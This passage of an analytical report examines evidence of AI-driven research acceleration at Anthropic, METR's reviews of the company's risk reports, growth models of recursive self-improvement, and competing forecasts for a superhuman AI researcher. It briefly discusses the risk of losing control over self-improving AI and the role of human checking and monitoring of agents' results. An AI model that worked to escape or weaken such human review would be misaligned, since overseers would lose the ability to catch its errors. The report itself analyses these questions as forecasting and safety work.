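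Together, these objections make it quite plausible that the true figure is below 1.9. They are weaker evidence that progress didn't accelerate at all, because even with Ord's correction, it is about 40% faster than before. But his figure also comes from tests with clear answers, and it doesn't show how much of the remaining acceleration is due to AI.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

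METR had already found problems with how Anthropic assessed this risk. In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. One of Anthropic's main pieces of evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, the wording of its questions and the limited choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the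 lack of any public reports that the model had automated a key field.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how risk could increase if AI sped up research substantially before automating it completely. Six months later, METR found a large acceleration of this kind at a company where people were still directing the research.

On 5 November, alongside its main assessment, METR published a review of the same section in Anthropic's August risk report. After reading both the public and private versions, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as KSL quotes it. Anthropic said in the public version that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The public statement was therefore accurate, but readers could not have known how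 close the figure was to two.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research acceleration at roughly two years of progress in one year. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, based on the new report and the policy, Anthropic seems to have crossed this threshold already. That is a reasonable reading of an estimate close to two, but the estimate and the threshold aren't exactly comparable. An earlier version of the policy measured progress in effective computing power and compared it with the average for 2018 to 2024, while METR compares AECI scores with those from March 2024 to October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 on one measure could therefore be above or below two on the other.

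It also matters whether the threshold counts all the acceleration or only the part AI causes. If it counts only AI's part, METR's central estimates imply about 1.7, which is still below two.

On the day METR's report came out, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. The company has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current speed and what it expects from its next models. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do in response.

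## What the evidence implies for the timing of recursive self-improvement

A company can double its rate of progress while people still choose the questions and check the answers. Its progress might then keep accelerating, hold steady or slow down again, depending largely on how much of the work people still have to do and how quickly useful ideas get harder to find.

### How partial automation limits speed

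By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 80% of a 100-day research project ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days (8 + 20) and goes about 3.6 times as fast. If the AI became another ten times faster, the project would still take almost 21 days.

Giving AI more of the work helps much more than making the AI faster:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
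|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI works 100 times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from 95% to 99% triples the speed of the whole project. Progress could therefore look modest for years and then jump when AI takes over the last few tasks. For the same reason, the timing of recursive self-improvement depends heavily on the tasks agents do worst, such as choosing questions and recognising bad results.

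The real limits are looser than these, because teams can change how they work. A researcher who can test ten ideas in a day doesn't need to be as good at picking the best one, so fast AI work can replace some of the slow human work.

### When progress would keep accelerating

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI would keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

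d*A*/d*t* ∝ *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | Algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method halves the computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability |
| d*A*/d*t* | The speed at which *A* is rising |
| *R* | Research input, meaning all the work that goes into finding better methods |
| *λ* | How much extra research helps: doubling *R* multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^*λ* |
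| *β* | How quickly improvements get harder to find as *A* rises |

If a fixed number of people do all the research, the growth rate of *A* falls over time whenever *β* is above zero. This matches the history of industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

AI could change this because better methods produce better AI researchers. In the simplest version, *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* and dividing by *A* gives:

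growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth accelerates only if *λ* exceeds *β*. If the two are equal, *A* grows at a constant rate. If *β* is larger, *A* keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Limited computing power for experiments makes acceleration harder. Suppose AI work and experimental computing matter equally, so that *R* is proportional to the square root of each. If the amount of computing stays fixed, *R* rises only with the square root of *A*, and growth accelerates only if *λ*/2 exceeds *β*. The table shows how long successive doublings of *A* would take, in months, if the first one took a year:

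| Case | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| *λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.6 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4, fixed computing for experiments | 12 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 |

If the supply of computing is fixed, progress slows down in the case where it would otherwise accelerate. It slows even more if AI researchers can't make up for missing experiments, because extra researchers would have to wait for chips. Nobody has a good estimate of how far researchers can substitute for computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that tried to estimate this from the relative prices of labour and computing, but its results were inconclusive.

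Meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't by itself imply a sudden change. In the first row, the doubling times keep shrinking until *A* becomes infinite, which Cunningham and colleagues call an intelligence explosion. With these values, that would take almost eight years, though some physical limit would intervene before then.

Progress can also accelerate for a while without meeting the condition, because companies keep buying chips. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this financial loop to work more slowly than the research loop, and shortages of power or capital could weaken it.

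### How strong the feedback is now

Research input may not rise as fast as *A*, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the connection in steps. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

(*λ*/*β*) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set *λ*/*β* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that models gain about 6.5 points when efficiency rises 2.7-fold. Each point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

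To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have multiplied research effort about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

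They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, and research effort includes experiments. Correcting either problem would lower the 9%. But the 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast efficiency and research inputs have grown:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in research inputs per year | Gain per point that the loop needs |
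|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, the paper's choice | 3-fold, the paper's choice | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% to 14% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

Cunningham and colleagues list the 3.5-fold and 10-fold figures among existing estimates of progress across the whole process of building a model. If the 10-fold figure is right, a 9% gain would be enough. They assume fivefold growth in research inputs only as an illustration, but inputs may well be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

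The calculation is therefore useful for seeing what matters, but it is weak evidence that the loop falls short. Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, describe the calibration as "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What METR's later data change

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the recent gain could be much larger. In the Slack polls that METR saw at Anthropic, staff estimates of their own productivity doubled within a few months. At Anthropic's recent pace of roughly 1.5 index points a month, a doubling over four months would be a 12% gain per point, and a doubling over three months would be 17%. This range includes the 15% threshold, but the polls are very weak evidence.

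The benchmark data provide a rough check that doesn't depend on staff estimates. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply a gain of about 17 index points a year, 10 from additional training compute and 7 from better algorithms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) implies that AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7 times, which would be 29 points a year. If training compute still contributes 10, algorithms must now contribute 19, about 2.7 times as much as before.

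A 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research effort. If *λ* is 1, research effort has to rise 2.7-fold, an average of about 5% per point over 20 index points. If *λ* is 0.5, it has to rise about 7.5-fold, or 11% per point. Both averages are below 15%, although the gain from the latest models may be higher.

METR's findings therefore support the view that the feedback is strengthening, but they don't show that it has become self-sustaining. Anthropic's acceleration also happened while its computing power was growing, so the acceleration can't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

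The feedback could also be weaker than capability index scores imply. If Ramez Naam is right that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks agents can do at OpenAI by a factor of 33, those scores overstate how much agents add to research.

However, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and finds no sign that this gap is growing rapidly. Naam measures the gap differently, inferring the benchmark horizon from a general capability index. If horizons double every four months, Redwood Research's gap would take only four to six months to close, and Naam's about 20.

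METR's later data don't settle this disagreement, because its main estimate comes from benchmarks, which Naam distrusts. Its interviews provide separate evidence that AI is speeding up real research, but mostly by assisting people. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid improvement in capabilities relevant to AI research, yet models still failed to design useful evaluations. Naam's doubts therefore remain strongest for work that software can't check.

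### Forecasts of different events

People use "recursive self-improvement" for quite different events. Cunningham and Whitfill note that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback from AI into its own development. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic reserves it for full autonomy.

According to therandomarchivist's personal blog, *2027*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", describing researchers and models working together on the next models. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) began some time ago by the loosest definition, but there is no public evidence that it has begun by Anthropic's definition.

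The main forecasts and targets also describe different events:

| Source | Event | Timing or probability | Condition or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Range across the forecasters |
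| Clark, May 2026 | AI that can build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | A smaller model might do it first |
| Clark, October 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Expected in 2027 instead of 2028 | Based partly on recent tests of research taste |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a probability |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | Slower progress if companies or governments intervene |
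| Experts and superforecasters, August 2025 | Effective computing power grows three times as fast by 2029 | Median of 20% for experts, 8% for superforecasters | Made before most of the recent acceleration |

OpenAI could meet its target without building a superhuman AI researcher. The Indian Express quotes the company as aiming for a system that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". Such a system might choose its own questions and make useful discoveries but still be worse at research than OpenAI's staff.

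Even a superhuman AI researcher, as the AI Futures Project defines it, wouldn't necessarily replace people, because the definition compares AI working alone with people who have no AI. People and AI working together might still do better than either alone, which would give a company good reason to keep its researchers.

A system could meet Clark's definition by building a better successor without human help, even if it took longer or cost more than a company's usual team and so didn't speed up AI progress. Conversely, progress could accelerate on its own while people still approve each training run.

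Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either, although I. J. Good thought it would. In the model above, growth still slows if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

The forecast that AI will outperform experts at nearly everything also assumes that gains in AI research will carry over to other work. AI might rapidly get better at tasks with clear tests, such as improving training code, without making similar progress at messy work elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Better research could still lead to methods that help everywhere, such as ways for models to learn from far fewer examples.

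Some forecasts differ even when they define the event the same way. The AI Futures Project and thezvi both discuss a superhuman AI researcher, but they give different probabilities for 2027. thezvi still thinks that if nobody tries to slow down, it would be surprising, though not shocking, for nothing close to one to exist by the end of 2028. Two forecasters who put the probability at 45% and 60% would disagree much less than headlines about 2027 and 2028 suggest.

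### How much weight the 2027 forecasts can bear

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It comes before a superhuman AI researcher because it leaves out most research judgement.

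In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. They now prefer a new method to extrapolating time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The new method tracks how much AI speeds up engineers and estimates how quickly the extra speed doubles. If an engineer goes from 1.5 to 2 and then 3 times the original speed, the extra speed has doubled twice, from 0.5 to 1 to 2. Speedup is closer to what matters than time horizons are, but the method depends on estimates that people often get wrong.

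METR's report then changed the forecasts more than any other source. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Their methods give a range of dates:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Earlier model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI | Median of February 2027 |
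| Continuing the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in AI's contribution per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Continuing the growth in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. An acceleration this large was very unlikely under the original model, so only its most extreme runs match it. If something outside the model caused part of the acceleration, such as a one-off jump from a larger training run, these extreme runs will predict too much further growth. The forecasters also tried keeping only runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May. This gave later dates because the May figure implied slower growth than most of the runs that matched the November figure alone.

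The index-point method uses nearly the same quantity as Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. It gives December 2027 if staff reports of AI's contribution are accurate, and July if AI had contributed almost nothing a year earlier and all the gain came since. The second date is earlier because a lower starting point means a steeper rise to extrapolate. With so few data points, it is hard to tell how much of that rise will continue.

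The August 2025 survey now looks too cautious, although the event it covered, a threefold increase in the growth of effective computing power, hasn't happened. Effective computing power combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already close to a doubling in the pace of capability gains. The two measures differ, and Anthropic is only one company, but the estimate makes a tripling by 2029 more plausible than it seemed in 2025.

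### When people have to check the results

Weak self-assessment is one reason autonomous research could arrive later than these forecasts suggest. Suppose AI does everything in a project except the final checks, which take people 10% of the time the whole project used to take. The project can then go at most ten times as fast. If agents could reliably identify half the results as sound, people would only have to check the other half, and the limit would rise to twenty times as fast.

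Today's agents often can't tell sound results from faulty ones, so a company has to keep people checking the results, find another way to test them, or accept more mistakes. If it accepts a faulty result, later experiments may waste time and computing power building on it. An agent that produces ten times as many findings could even slow recursive self-improvement if people spend most of their time finding the false ones.

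External tests can replace much of this checking. Redwood Research estimates that agents' time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than on METR's suite. If horizons double every four months, this gap equals about 17 months of progress. Agents could therefore work autonomously on the parts of AI research with good tests well before they can do so on the rest.

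Agents may do these parts quickly and then run out of easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements also have a firm limit. If a program already runs at 50% efficiency on a chip, no agent can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

Other parts of training can limit the total gain too. Suppose two stages each use half the computing power, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much computing power, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Even if that stage needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Progress could accelerate for a time and then stall until agents also improve the other stage, which might lack a quick test.

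Poor self-assessment therefore matters most for the arrival of AI that builds its successor with no human checking, which is how Clark and Anthropic define recursive self-improvement. It is less of an obstacle to AI that speeds up research while people review the results. A company could speed up its research a lot even if its AI assesses itself poorly, provided people check the results and the checking doesn't take up too much of the work.

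Companies may also keep checking agents' work after the agents become accurate enough not to need it. Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement could increase the risk of losing control over AI, which makes monitoring more important. A person who approves training runs for safety reasons would slow the loop even if they never found a mistake.

### How deliberate slowdowns affect the forecasts

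A forecast that assumes no slowdown differs from a prediction of what will happen. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays it beyond 2027. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Two forecasters may therefore agree completely even if one reports 60%, assuming no slowdown, and the other reports 42%.

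The length of the delay would depend on the kind of slowdown. If a company in November 2026 expected to reach a milestone in ten months, halving its pace of progress from then on would move the date from September 2027 to July 2028. A six-month pause in training might delay the milestone by less than six months if the company kept buying chips and improving its methods on smaller models. A pause at one company would also do less to delay the date when any company first reached the milestone if its competitors continued.

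OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. Amodei made the call while METR was at Anthropic, according to ETV Bharat. In October, METR still found progress at about twice the earlier rate, but October would be too early to see much effect from a slowdown that began in September.

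By early December, Anthropic had taken some steps on its own towards the goals in Amodei's second essay on pacing. thezvi reports that OpenAI had suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models as one way to monitor progress. This could help outsiders tell whether companies are slowing down, but it would be less informative about gains from post-training, which can make a model much more useful without improving its base model.

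Slowdowns can also happen for reasons unrelated to the risks of self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Fewer data centres would mean less computing power for experiments as well as training. In the growth model, a lasting shortage could prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, while a short construction delay would mainly postpone it.
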